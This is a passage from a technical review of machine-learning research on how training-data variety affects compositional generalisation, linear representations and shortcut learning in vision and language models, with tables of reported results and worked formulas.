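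With four times as many images of the same combinations, accuracy on unseen combinations was still 60% to 80% lower than on seen ones. However, this test used k = 1, so each colour appeared with only one shape. A network that used colour to identify both colour and shape would get every training image right but the shape in every unseen combination wrong, and more images of the same combinations could not reveal the mistake. More images also didn't help in a better test, which used photographs of real objects with k = 2, where colour no longer determines shape.

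More combinations did help. The table gives accuracy on unseen combinations of digit and colour, with 60,000 training images in every case.

| Network | 4 of 10 colours per digit | 8 of 10 colours per digit |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.0% | 95.1% |
| Vision transformer | 71.0% | 94.5% |

Increasing the number of values also helped, even when k stayed the same and training therefore covered a smaller share of the grid. So the number of values matters as well as the share of combinations covered.

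### Decodable and linear representations

A concept is *decodable* if a linear probe can recover it from the representation after training on every combination of concept values. Being *linearly factored* is a stronger condition, which requires the representation to be a sum of vectors, one for each value, such as "red" and "square".

| Image | Linearly factored | Only decodable |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
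| Blue square | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Red circle | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Blue circle (unseen) | (1, 1) | (0.25, 2) |

A classifier trained on the first three images labels an image blue if its first coordinate is above 0.5. This rule classifies the blue circle correctly in the first representation but not in the second. Colour is still decodable in the second representation, because a probe trained on all four images could use the rule 2x + 0.8y > 1.

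Uselis and colleagues measure how close a representation f(x) is to being linearly factored with

R² = 1 − Σ‖f(x) − f̂(x)‖² / Σ‖f(x) − f̄‖²

where f̄ is the average representation and f̂(x) is the closest approximation to f(x) that uses one vector per value. An R² of 1 means that the sums are exact. The second representation in the table has an R² of 0.89 and still gives the wrong answer, so a high score doesn't guarantee generalisation. The team also measures *orthogonality*, the average cosine between the vectors of different concepts, which is zero if they are all perpendicular.

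As training covered more of the grid, the networks went through three rough phases.

| Combinations in training | Accuracy of a probe trained on all combinations | Structure | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Below 80% | Concepts entangled | About chance |
| 25% to 75% | About 100% | Linearity begins to appear | 60% to 80% |
| Over 75% | About 100% | R² above 0.8, cosine below 0.1 | Above 90% on most datasets |

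For coloured digits, 10% coverage means that each digit has a single colour, so the failure in the first phase is partly due to the ambiguity described above. The other two phases are more informative because they show that networks contained all the information about both concepts well before they could use it on new combinations.

Because the team controlled the coverage, the experiment shows that covering more combinations caused both the linear structure and the better accuracy. It doesn't show whether the linear structure itself improved accuracy, because testing that would require changing the structure while keeping the coverage fixed.

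### Why two combinations per value can be enough

We have a good mathematical reason to expect linear structure to help generalisation. Suppose a network with a linearly factored representation has seen six of the nine combinations of three colours and three shapes.

| | Square | Circle | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | seen | seen | unseen |
| Green | unseen | seen | seen |
| Blue | seen | unseen | seen |

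Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the vectors for the colours and b₁, b₂ and b₃ those for the shapes. The red triangle, in cell (1,3), is a₁ + b₃. We can compute it from three seen cells, as (1,2) minus (2,2) plus (2,3):

(a₁ + b₂) − (a₂ + b₂) + (a₂ + b₃) = a₁ + b₃

A red circle minus a green circle plus a green triangle gives a red triangle. The other two unseen cells follow in the same way.

Uselis and colleagues prove that this works for any n, provided the concept vectors are sufficiently independent. Two combinations per value are then enough to build a linear classifier that is correct on the whole grid. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, that is 200 of the 10,000 combinations.

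The seen combinations also have to connect all the values, as they do in the team's design. Suppose red and green appear only with squares and circles, and blue and yellow only with triangles and stars. Each value still appears in two combinations, but no sum of seen images gives a red triangle.

The theorem assumes that the representation is already linear, so it gives the amount of data needed to train a new classifier, not the network itself. If varied pre-training produced such a representation, a classifier could learn a task from narrow data and still handle new combinations.

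Existing pre-trained networks only partly fit this description. When the team estimated the concept vectors from two combinations per value, the best network in every dataset exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one concept, but no network was accurate on every concept. CLIP did best on colours, and DINOv2, a network pre-trained on images without labels, did best on concepts such as shape and orientation.

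Linear probes trained on frozen networks still needed varied data too. The table shows their accuracy on unseen combinations of colour and abstract shape as the share of the grid in the probes' training data varies.

| Frozen network | 25% | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pre-trained on ImageNet | 59% | 67% | 75% | 79% |
| CLIP, ViT-L | 61% | 70% | 75% | 76% |
| DINO, ViT-L | 68% | 78% | 84% | 86% |

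CLIP did about as well as the ImageNet network, although it had learned from roughly 300 times as many images, and much more varied ones. The shapes in this test are unlike anything a caption would describe, which may be why CLIP's more varied training data didn't help. But the result fits poorly with the idea that varied pre-training makes representations linear in general.

### What reliable generalisation requires

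The 2025 theorem shows that linear structure is enough for generalisation. The same three researchers later asked whether it is also necessary, in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. They consider a fixed network with a linear classifier for each concept, and require three things of it:

- *Divisibility*: the classifiers have a region of the representation space for every combination of values.
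- *Transferability*: classifiers trained on any of the allowed training sets are correct on every combination.
- *Stability*: classifiers trained on different allowed sets give the same probabilities for every image.

The theorem covers m concepts with two values each. The allowed training sets can be either all those with 2^(m−1) + 1 combinations, one more than half the total, or all those made up of one combination and the m others that differ from it in a single concept. For two colours and two shapes, both rules allow any three of the four images. If the three conditions hold and gradient descent trains the classifiers with a cross-entropy loss, the representation must be linearly factored, and the vector that separates a concept's two values must be perpendicular to the corresponding vector for every other concept.

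The proof relies on a known property of gradient descent. When a linear classifier can separate two groups of points perfectly, training with this loss eventually finds the boundary with the widest margin, which lies midway between the closest points of the two groups. (The "points" here include averages of the images in a group.)

In a training set made up of one image and its neighbours, only one image has a different colour from the rest, so it must lie exactly on the edge of the margin, where the colour score is +1 or −1. Every image is the one with the different colour in some training set, and stability requires all the sets to give the same classifier. Every image's colour score is therefore exactly +1 or −1, whatever its shape.

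The team then shows that the closest points on either side of the boundary are two images that differ only in colour. Changing the colour therefore always moves the representation by the same vector, which means the representation is linearly factored. Changing the shape doesn't affect the colour score, so the shape vector must be perpendicular to the colour vector.

Changing the earlier example shows why perpendicular vectors matter. With the red square at (0, 0), the blue square at (1, 0), the red circle at (−0.6, 1) and the blue circle at (0.4, 1), the representation is perfectly factored, with an R² of 1. But a classifier trained on the first three images still puts its colour boundary at 0.5 on the first coordinate, so it misclassifies the blue circle as red. Computing where the blue circle should be, as in the 3-by-3 grid, could avoid the error, but ordinary training doesn't do that.

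The team also proves the converse, that a linearly factored representation with perpendicular concepts satisfies the conditions. But neither result shows that varied data will produce such a representation.

Stability is also a very strong condition, as the team acknowledges. Without it, a network can classify every combination correctly with a representation that is far from linear, because each point can move within its region without changing any answer. Real networks may be only roughly stable, and the theorem doesn't bound how far from linear their representations could then be.

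### How linear are real networks?

The team measured several versions of CLIP, SigLIP (a similar model with a different loss) and DINO on three datasets: simple shapes, photographs of objects on a robotic platform, and rendered animals in different places. Each dataset has four to seven concepts.

| Measure | Pre-trained networks | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.12 to 0.42 |
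| Average cosine between different concepts | 0.09 to 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Average cosine within a concept | 0.53 to 0.55 | not given |

This R² is stricter than the one in the 2025 experiments. The team discards directions that the probes don't use, then rescales the rest to have equal variance so that one dominant concept can't inflate the score. In a constructed example where the representation contained no information about one of two concepts, rescaling lowered R² from 0.991 to 0.564. Even the lower figure is within the range of the pre-trained networks, so a score of 0.5 is hard to interpret on its own. The comparison with the untrained network is more useful. It shows that pre-training makes representations more linear but leaves much of their variation unexplained.

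For comparison, two random directions in 768 dimensions, the output size of one common CLIP model, have an average absolute cosine of about 0.03. The concept directions in trained networks are therefore further from perpendicular than random directions would be, but much closer to it than those in the untrained network.

Networks with a higher R² were also more accurate on unseen combinations. This held on all three datasets, whether the probes were trained on 0.1% of the combinations or 99.9%. It also held for CLIP-style models, tested without trained probes on images with unusual adjective-noun pairings.

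The theory predicts this correlation, but the trained networks being compared differ in size, data and training objective, so some other difference might explain both the more linear representations and the higher accuracy. The two measurements also depend on the same probes, since R² counts only the directions that the probes use.

### The linear representation hypothesis

These results bear on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that neural networks represent concepts as directions in the space of their activations. An early example came from word vectors, in which "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman". *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) formalises the hypothesis by writing a network's internal state as a sum of vectors, one per concept, which is the same as linear factorisation.

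Others use the name "linear representation hypothesis" for weaker claims. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, that every feature a network uses is a linear direction, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers in a spiral. The weak version is hard to refute, because showing that one network doesn't represent one concept linearly doesn't rule out linear representations of other concepts or in other networks.

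Some counterexamples to the strong version are compatible with linear factorisation. For example, seven vectors arranged in a circle can represent the days of the week and still add to the vectors for other concepts. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh found something similar in a CLIP model, where the vectors for an object's orientation lie on a smooth curve.

They present their theorem as an explanation for the hypothesis, since any network that generalises reliably to new combinations would need linear representations. The explanation applies only to the layer that feeds the classifier, in networks that meet all three conditions. Lee and colleagues point out that earlier theoretical arguments for the hypothesis are also limited to this layer.

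Linear structure may depend on the amount of data about a concept as well as its variety. Lee and colleagues cite a study that found linear representations in language models for relations whose members often appear together in text, such as countries and their capitals, but not for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives.

### From new combinations to other shifts

For robustness, it matters whether a direction learned from one kind of image still works on another. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested this with 46 image networks in *Do vision models know that three is three?* They asked, for example, whether the change from two to three moves the representation in the same direction for handwritten digits, raised fingers, dots and spheres. The table shows how often they could detect a consistent direction within one kind of image, and how often it carried over to another.

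| Change | Within one kind of image | Between kinds of image |
|---|---|---|
| Two to three | 100.0% | 46.9% |
| Clean to dirty | 99.5% | 51.8% |
| Dry to wet | 97.8% | 18.3% |
| Bright to dark | 99.5% | 77.2% |
| Ancient to modern | 100.0% | 81.7% |

Most networks therefore have several directions for the same concept, which Sonthalia and colleagues call *fragmented linearity*. This would explain how a representation can look linear on photographs and still fail on drawings.

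CLIP's directions were more consistent across kinds of image than those of a network trained on class labels. For the change from two to three, CLIP's direction from each kind of image had an average cosine of 0.08 to 0.29 with the changes in other kinds. For the label-trained network, most of these averages were no better than chance and none was above 0.05. This fits the idea that varied pre-training helps, but the training objective also seems to matter. The "dirty kitchen" direction generalised to other rooms much better in a network pre-trained to fill in hidden parts of images than in CLIP (0.57 against 0.25).

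Web data also can't match the variety that worked in the small experiments. Twenty concepts with ten values each have 10²⁰ combinations, and 75% of those is far more than any existing image collection contains. Uselis and colleagues found that many plausible pairs, such as "melted apple", appear rarely or never, even in LAION-400M.

But the 75% figure may not apply at that scale. It comes from grids with two concepts and at most 60 values each, where adding values made generalisation easier even as coverage fell. CLIP's representation is partly linear despite its sparse training data, so partial linearity doesn't seem to require such high coverage. We don't know how the required coverage changes with the number of concepts.

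A new combination is a fairly mild distribution shift because the network has already seen each part. A sketch is a new combination only for a network that has seen other sketches, as CLIP has.

For a network trained only on photographs, "sketch" is a new style, and we can't compute its vector from those in the 3-by-3 grid. If the representation stays linear, the new style adds the same vector s to every image's representation and changes a classifier's score by w·s, where w is the classifier's weight vector. Training on varied photographs can make w perpendicular to the differences between the styles of those photographs, but nothing in that training makes w perpendicular to s.

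## How does variety in language and sequence data keep a model from learning shortcuts?

The last of the five explanations is that varied training data keeps a model from learning shortcuts. The clearest evidence comes from text and other sequences, because researchers can generate the training data themselves and know exactly which shortcuts it allows.

Pre-training makes language models more robust too. *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) tested models on a different kind of text from the one they were trained on. One task was to judge how similar two sentences are in meaning. An LSTM, an older type of network, lost over 35% of its performance on the unfamiliar text, while RoBERTa, a pre-trained transformer, did slightly better than on familiar text. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because BERT, another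 pre-trained transformer, learned from about three billion *tokens* (words or pieces of words), while GloVe, a set of word vectors used by some of the older models, came from about 840 billion. Larger versions of BERT were also no more robust than smaller ones.

In *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness*, however, Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) compared ten models and found that pre-trained transformers were less robust than older models when some of the data was noisy. Both studies compare networks that differ in design as well as pre-training, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of pre-training. Experiments on small networks can avoid this problem by changing only the data.

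### Two ways to copy a token

In *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025) built a task that a network can solve in two ways, only one of which still works after a distribution shift. Each sequence contains the same trigger token twice, with random filler around each occurrence. After the second trigger, the network has to output the token that followed the first.

An *induction head* is a part of a transformer that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token after it. It solves the task wherever the triggers are. But in each training sequence, the number of filler tokens before the first trigger equals the number between the answer and the second trigger. If this number, the gap, is ℓ, the answer is at position ℓ + 2 and the second trigger is at position 2ℓ + 3. A network can therefore find the answer from the second trigger's position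 alone. For example, if the second trigger is at position 9, then ℓ = 3 and the network can copy the token at position 5.

This *positional shortcut* gets every training sequence right. It fails on a test sequence with one filler token before the first trigger and five before the second. The second trigger is still at position 9, but the answer is at position 3, so the shortcut copies a filler token.

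### Why varied gaps weaken the shortcut

Kawata and colleagues analyse a single-layer transformer trained with one large gradient step on each of its two weight matrices. At first, each position in a sequence of length T gets 1/T of the attention. The step then creates two kinds of link in the attention weights.

A positional link connects the position of the second trigger to the position of the answer. Every gap needs its own link, because both positions depend on the gap. A content link connects a trigger to whatever token follows the same trigger earlier in the sequence. Every gap strengthens the same content link. If a fraction q(ℓ) of the training sequences have gap ℓ and there are N different triggers, the strengths are roughly

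positional link for gap ℓ: q(ℓ) / T(ℓ)

content link for each trigger: (1/N) × Σ q(ℓ) / T(ℓ)

where T(ℓ) = 2ℓ + 3 and the sum runs over all the gaps. The table gives the results for two triggers.

| Gaps in training | Strongest positional link | Content link for each trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 3 only | 0.111 | 0.056 |
| 3 to 8, equally often | 0.019 | 0.038 |

The positional link is twice as strong as the content link when there is a single gap, and half as strong when there are six. Spreading the gaps divides the positional signal among six links, while the content link weakens only because the sequences are longer. Kawata and colleagues trained networks on these two datasets and found the same change in the attention weights.

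They summarise the variety of the gaps with the *max-sum ratio*:

R = max(q(ℓ)/ℓ) / Σ q(ℓ)/ℓ

This is approximately the strongest positional link divided by the sum of all the links, with ℓ in place of T(ℓ) because the two grow together. A single gap gives R = 1, and a lower value means more variety.

The ratio R depends on the size of the gaps as well as the width of their range. If the gaps 1, 2, 3 and 4 are equally common, R is 1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4), or about 0.48. For the gaps 10, 11, 12 and 13, it is about 0.28. R is higher in the first dataset because a gap of 1 produces a much stronger positional link than a gap of 4, so one link dominates. In the second, the links for gaps of 10 and 13 are nearly equal in strength.

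### The threshold

Kawata and colleagues prove that the ratio R determines which solution the network learns. If R is below a threshold of order 1/N, the trained network copies the right token for every pair of gaps that fits in its context. If R is above a second, higher threshold, also of order 1/N, the network fails on some test sequences. They prove this for unlimited training data, and a version for finite data holds with high probability.

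Although another kind of variety suppresses the shortcut, having more triggers makes the shortcut's competitor, the induction head, harder to learn. The positional links are the same for every trigger, but each trigger needs its own content link, which only 1/N of the sequences strengthen.

The theory also suggests how to choose the gaps to limit compute. The compute needed to run a transformer grows with the square of the sequence length, so long gaps require a lot of it. Suppose there are four triggers and R has to be at most 1/4. If all gaps are equally common, they must range from 1 to 31, and the average squared gap is 336. The solution that needs the least compute uses only the gaps 1 to 4, with frequencies of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, which makes q(ℓ)/ℓ the same for each. Its average squared gap is 10.

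The proof depends on strong simplifications. The input at each position already includes the previous token, which a transformer normally needs an extra layer to retrieve. Training also takes only one step on each matrix. Kawata and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary three-layer transformer with AdamW on the same task. Again, a wider range of gaps raised accuracy on unequal gaps and reduced the errors typical of the shortcut, although the transition was less sharp.

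### Facts that depend on their context

Varied positions also matter when a network has to learn facts. In *Facts in Stats*, low-diversity training produced poor features and damaged good ones, and retraining the last layer barely helped. Each fact and each background pattern appeared about equally often at every level of diversity, so only the number of combinations of the two changed.

How much low diversity hurt depended on what varied between patterns. When the patterns differed in their filler text but always put the fact in the same two positions, low diversity only slightly delayed learning. When the positions differed, models trained on one or two patterns per fact recalled facts almost perfectly in familiar patterns but failed to recall them in others. A model can reliably find a fact by its position if that position is fixed. Otherwise, it has to learn to separate the fact from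 the surrounding text, and narrow data does little to train that ability.

The team then looked for the faulty parts by copying components from a well-trained model into a new one and training the rest on low-diversity data. Copying either the attention patterns or the token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input) was enough for the model to put facts in the right place. To recall the right fact, it also needed the well-trained model's last layer, which did not help when copied alone. These results explain why retraining the last layer failed, and they show that the model had the capacity to generalise but didn't learn to do so by itself.

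The best level of diversity depended on how long the models were trained. After 3,000 steps, models with intermediate diversity were best at recalling facts in new patterns, but by 16,000 steps the models with the most varied data had caught up.

### How many tasks does a model need?

An induction head performs a simple form of *in-context learning*, in which a model works out a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. For in-context learning, variety means how varied the pre-training tasks are.

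*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) uses tasks simple enough to compare a transformer with the best possible solutions. Each sequence lists inputs x and targets y = w·x plus noise, and the network predicts every target from the pairs before it. The task is the vector w, which stays the same throughout a sequence and comes from a fixed list of M vectors.

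A network could memorise the list and average the vectors on it, giving more weight to those that fit the examples better:

ŵ = Σ pᵢwᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Eᵢ/2σ²)

where Eᵢ is the total squared error of wᵢ on the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise. This gives the lowest possible loss on the training tasks but does badly on tasks far from the list. Alternatively, the network could use ridge regression, which works for any task:

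ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where X contains the earlier inputs and y their targets.

With up to about 64 tasks in eight dimensions, the transformer behaved like the memorising solution. As the number of tasks rose, it moved towards ridge regression. Below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), training on more sequences from the same tasks made the transformer memorise more. Above that threshold, more sequences brought it closer to ridge regression, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss.

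The threshold grew only linearly with dimension, from about 2¹⁴ tasks in 8 dimensions to 2¹⁶ in 32. The number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially, so the network can't be generalising just because the training tasks cover it.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses a trade-off between loss and complexity to explain when a network memorises its training tasks and when it learns a general solution. Memorising fits the training tasks better, but the memorised solution gets more complex with each added task, while the general one does not. Training favours simple solutions at first, and a better fit matters more as data accumulates. With an intermediate number of tasks, the network therefore generalises early and memorises later. The paper's model of this trade-off has three free parameters and predicts a transformer's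 outputs almost perfectly without using the transformer's weights.

On this account, the time before memorising takes over grows faster than the number of tasks. Raventós and colleagues trained small networks for four times as long and found that the threshold did not move, though even longer training might still move it. They also found that stronger weight decay lowered the threshold and that making a small network larger raised it. Both effects make sense if memorising is the more complex solution.

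### The spread of the tasks

A large set of training tasks can still lack variety. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) varied how different the tasks were by drawing task vectors from a cap on a ten-dimensional sphere, made up of all vectors within an angle φ of a fixed direction. When φ was less than about 120°, the trained transformers did well only on tasks inside the cap. When φ was larger, they had low error on tasks in every direction, including those almost opposite the centre of the cap.

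In ten dimensions, a cap of 120° covers about 94% of the sphere, so this is less of an extrapolation than it sounds. The result is still surprising, because the best solution for the training distribution never predicts a vector outside the cap.

Both the number and spread of the training tasks matter. Goddard and colleagues trained 480 networks on between four and 2,048 tasks from caps of different widths. Networks trained on few tasks failed even on new tasks inside the cap. Those trained on many tasks from a narrow cap handled new tasks inside it but not outside. Networks handled all tasks only when the training tasks were numerous and widely spread.

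*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (Kwon, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account for a simplified transformer with one layer of linear attention. Its training tasks come from several subspaces, such as two different planes. The model learns to solve tasks anywhere in the span of these subspaces, even though no training task combines vectors from different ones.

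With many examples in the prompt, the average of y times x is close to the task vector w. The trained network keeps the part of this average that lies in the span of the training tasks and discards the rest. If the test tasks are tilted out of the span by an angle θ, the expected squared error is

q sin²θ + σ²

where q is the dimension of the span. Inside the span, θ is zero and only the noise remains. At 90°, the network does no better than it would by always predicting zero. A small GPT-2 model, which is an ordinary transformer, showed the same pattern. New mixtures of familiar tasks therefore resemble new combinations of known colours and shapes, while a new direction resembles a style that a vision model has never seen.

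But the span of the task vectors can't explain the 120° threshold, because even a 15° cap spans all ten dimensions. Kwon and colleagues assume that the task vectors average to zero, but in a narrow cap they all point roughly the same way, so a full transformer can specialise in that pattern.

Variety can also speed up learning. When two groups of tasks share some directions, those directions are twice as prominent in the training data as the others. The network learns them first and then learns the rest quickly. This shortens the slowest part of training by at most about 17%, according to an approximate calculation.

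### Learning roles instead of tokens

Variety can also lead a network to represent a token's role separately from the token itself. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers on sequences with the pattern ABA or ABB. Each input contains one complete example, such as "cat dog dog", followed by two new tokens, such as "sun moon", and the network has to complete the pattern with "moon".

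To test whether a network represented roles, researchers took its average activations at the third token for each pattern and swapped one average for the other, leaving the tokens unchanged. If the network uses an abstract role, it should give the answer for the other pattern. The *flip rate* is the share of prompts where this happens.

| What varied | Flip rate with less variety | Flip rate with more variety |
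|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | near 0% (200 examples) | 100% (100,000 examples) |
| Tokens restricted to one role | near 0% (all tokens) | 98% (no tokens) |
| Size of the vocabulary | 5% (100 tokens) | close to 100% (500 tokens) |
| Number of patterns, with 100 tokens | 5% (2 patterns) | 95% (10 patterns) |

Networks trained on only 200 examples did not generalise at all, so their low flip rate is no surprise. The second row is more informative because its networks did almost perfectly on ordinary test sequences without representing roles. Every token always had the same role, so they could use a shortcut and learn which tokens were As and which were Bs.

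Li and Webb tested for this shortcut by reversing the tokens' roles. Networks trained on fixed roles failed with a vocabulary of 100 tokens but passed with a much larger one, even when every token's role had been fixed in training. Perhaps learning thousands of separate roles was harder than learning the pattern.

Here, more tokens helped the general solution, while in the copying task more triggers hurt it, because the two shortcuts use different cues. A shortcut based on token identity gets more complicated as the vocabulary grows, but adding triggers doesn't affect one based on position. Variety seems to help when it disrupts the cue the shortcut depends on, which fits the finding that new styles help image models more than new classes do.

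The network's design mattered much less. A plain network without attention also reached a flip rate of 100%, although it took about twice as long to reach full accuracy.

Training data that favours a shortcut more strongly can sometimes help a model avoid relying on it. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) reports that two-layer models generalised more often as the imbalance towards a shortcut increased, doing so 77% of the time at an imbalance of 0.9. At an imbalance of 0.7 or more, one-layer models kept relying on the shortcut throughout 15,000 passes over the data, getting at least 90% of examples right when it worked and at most 20% when it didn't. A network's depth can therefore affect whether it learns a shortcut from biased data.

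The effect of longer training also depends on the task. Li and Webb's networks with small vocabularies first relied on token statistics and developed abstract roles much later. Below the task threshold, the regression networks went the other way, from general to memorised solutions. Memorising gives a lower training loss in regression, which favours the switch. It has no such advantage in the pattern task, because a network that has learned the rule can already answer every question correctly.

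### From toy tasks to large models

Large language models have induction heads and the role-detecting parts that Li and Webb found in their small networks. Large models also use two other kinds of attention head to apply a pattern to new tokens, while the small networks did this differently. Li and Webb suspect that those heads require training on more varied rules.

The numerical thresholds are harder to apply to ordinary text. The copying task has one shortcut and a known distribution of gaps. Ordinary text contains many possible shortcuts at once, and it is not clear what to count when computing its max-sum ratio. The toy results also suggest that training should settle on the general solution once the data is varied enough.

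Large models settle less clearly on one way of solving a task. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested saved versions of OLMo3 and Apertus, two families of language models with public training data, in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*. One test shows the model a list of sums whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, followed by a sum that breaks the sequence. The model can respond by doing the arithmetic or by continuing the count.

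OLMo3-32B got 81% of these right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Wen and colleagues call these swings *mode-hopping* and found them in tests of several other shortcuts, such as judging a claim by whether it sounds true. Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable throughout.

The experiments ruled out several simple explanations for the jumps. The jumps also appeared in the probabilities the model gave to each answer, so they did not come from a strict scoring rule. A single further training step hardly changed the model's behaviour, and averaging five saved versions reduced the jumps without removing them. The training data was in random order, so its overall variety was about the same before and after each jump.

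This is hard to reconcile with a theory in which the data distribution determines a single solution. Wen and colleagues propose that general and shallow solutions coexist in the model and compete for limited capacity, and that which one prevails depends on the particular documents in each stretch of training. Increasing the model's size doesn't end this competition. The 32-billion-parameter model generalised more often than the seven-billion-parameter one, but it showed the same jumps on harder tests.

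The jumps can affect what a model learns later. Wen and colleagues chose two versions of the model, one saved after 4.5 trillion tokens of training that did well on their tests and one saved after 4.9 trillion that did badly. After the same further training on mathematics, the earlier version scored 36.3% on a set of difficult science questions and the later one scored 29.8%.

In a small experiment, they also continued training an intermediate version of OLMo3-32B on documents selected from parts of the original training data that had made the model either do the arithmetic or continue the count. Each selection kept the model consistently doing the intended one, while with randomly chosen documents it kept switching between the two.

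## What would a formal theory need to assume about data and optimisation?

No training method can make a model robust to every distribution shift. Suppose a network is trained only on daytime photographs of animals, and two labelling rules agree on every daytime photograph but disagree on one taken at night. The training data can't show which rule is right, so whatever the network answers for the night photograph, there is a shifted distribution on which it is wrong. A theory therefore has to limit the shifts it covers. In their work on feature contamination, Zhang and colleagues do this by defining out-of-distribution (OOD) risk as a model's highest average loss over a chosen set of distributions that share the same core features.

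A theory also needs assumptions about optimisation, because a large network can reach zero training error on the same data with many solutions, and these can behave differently under shift.

### The task-diversity bound

One established approach treats pre-training as learning a representation that many tasks share. Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020), in *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, consider a network that learns t tasks from n examples each. It then freezes its representation and learns a new task from m examples. Apart from logarithmic factors, its excess error on the new task is at most on the order of

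(1/ν) × √((C(H) + t C(F)) / (nt)) + √(C(F)/m)

C(H) is the complexity of the possible representations, and C(F) is the complexity of the functions that turn a representation into an answer. The diversity ν measures how well the training tasks cover the features. If every training task depends on colour and none on shape, training does not reward representing shape, and the bound gives no guarantee for a task that depends on shape.

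Suppose C(H) is 10,000 and C(F) is 10, with 100 training tasks of 1,000 examples each and 1,000 examples of the new task. Leaving out constants, the bound is 0.33/ν + 0.10. When ν = 1 this is 0.43, compared with about 3.2 for learning the new task from scratch. When ν = 0.1 it is 3.4, which is no better than the bound for learning from scratch. Offsetting that loss of diversity would take 100 times as many examples per training task.

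The bound separates diversity from size, but it leaves out most of what matters for robustness. It assumes that every task, including the new one, has the same distribution of inputs, so it allows the labels to change but doesn't cover a shift from photographs to sketches. It also assumes that the network can express the true representation and that training finds the best fit to the data, so it doesn't explain why a network learns one good fit rather than another.

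*Transformers as Algorithms* (2023) applies a similar notion of diversity to in-context learning and points out the same limit. A model trained on many tasks may still fail on prompts longer than any in its training data, because longer prompts change the input and not only the task.

### Why many tasks favour a shared representation

In *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) ask which representation a network will learn. In their model, an invertible function generates each input x from d hidden variables, or *latents*. Each latent is +1 or −1 and could stand for a property such as shape or lighting. A representation "learns the world model" if it recovers the latents in a simple form.

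Fitting the data is not enough to single out that representation, because many scrambled versions of the latents contain the same information. The theory therefore assumes that training prefers simple solutions, and measures simplicity by *degree*. Any function of variables that are ±1 is a unique sum of products of those variables, and its degree is the number of variables in the longest product. For example, the larger of x₁ and x₂ is

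½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ − ½x₁x₂

which has degree 2.

A network can solve a task with a *flat* solution, computed directly from the input, or it can compute the latents first and then the answer. The complexity of the two-stage solution is the sum of the degrees of the representation's d outputs, plus the degree of the function that computes the answer from the latents. For a single task, the flat solution is never more complex, because multiplying out the two-stage solution gives a flat one whose degree is no higher than this sum.

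When many tasks share a representation, its degree counts only once towards the total. There are only 2ᵈ possible inputs, so a function of degree at most d can compute each of the d latents, and the whole representation adds at most d². Sharing it therefore lowers the total degree once the combined reduction across tasks exceeds d². The table assumes that each task has degree 5 on the input and 3 on the latents, a reduction of 2 per task, so with five latents 13 tasks are enough.

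| Number of tasks | Cost of flat solutions | Highest cost with a shared representation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 28 |
| 12 | 60 | 61 |
| 13 | 65 | 64 |
| 30 | 150 | 115 |

Only tasks that become simpler on the latents contribute to the saving. Zhang, Chen and Chen suggest that this is why some pre-training objectives work better than others. A network can reproduce a whole image by copying it, which doesn't require a representation of what the image shows, but filling in hidden parts is probably easier with one. They also point out that predicting the next word, or matching images with captions, amounts to solving many tasks at once.

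### Why the tasks need structure

More variety in the tasks doesn't always help. Zhang, Chen and Chen prove that if the tasks are a uniform random sample of all possible functions, their average complexity in the limit of many tasks is the same under every representation that keeps all the information. Scrambling the latents makes some tasks simpler and others more complex, but the full set of possible functions stays the same, so the changes cancel.

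The result is different if simple tasks are more common. Suppose that for each task we first draw a degree k from 1 to d, with a nonzero probability for every degree, and then draw a random function of the latents with degree at most k. As the number of tasks goes to infinity, the representation that keeps the tasks simplest overall has one latent in each coordinate, though the order and signs of the latents may change. Any other scrambling would make some of the simplest tasks more complex. This is a version of the linear representation hypothesis for ±1 variables, and it holds even though most of the tasks are non-linear.

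Tasks of degree k = 1, whose output is a single latent, play a special part in the proof. With three latents, consider the scrambled representation (z₁, z₁z₂, z₁z₃). Outputting z₂ requires multiplying two coordinates, but outputting z₁z₂ requires only one. If we never drew k = 1, these gains and losses would balance exactly, and the scrambled representation would require the same amount of computation as the true latents. The team conjectures that in many settings with more latents the theorem wouldn't need k = 1.

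The other assumptions are harder to relax. Every combination of latents has to be possible in pre-training, and there are about a million combinations for 20 latents and 10³⁰ for 100. The theorem also assumes that training finds the solution with the lowest total degree. Earlier studies found a bias toward low-degree solutions in several kinds of network, but the theorem doesn't show that gradient descent produces this bias.

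### When recovered latents help under shift

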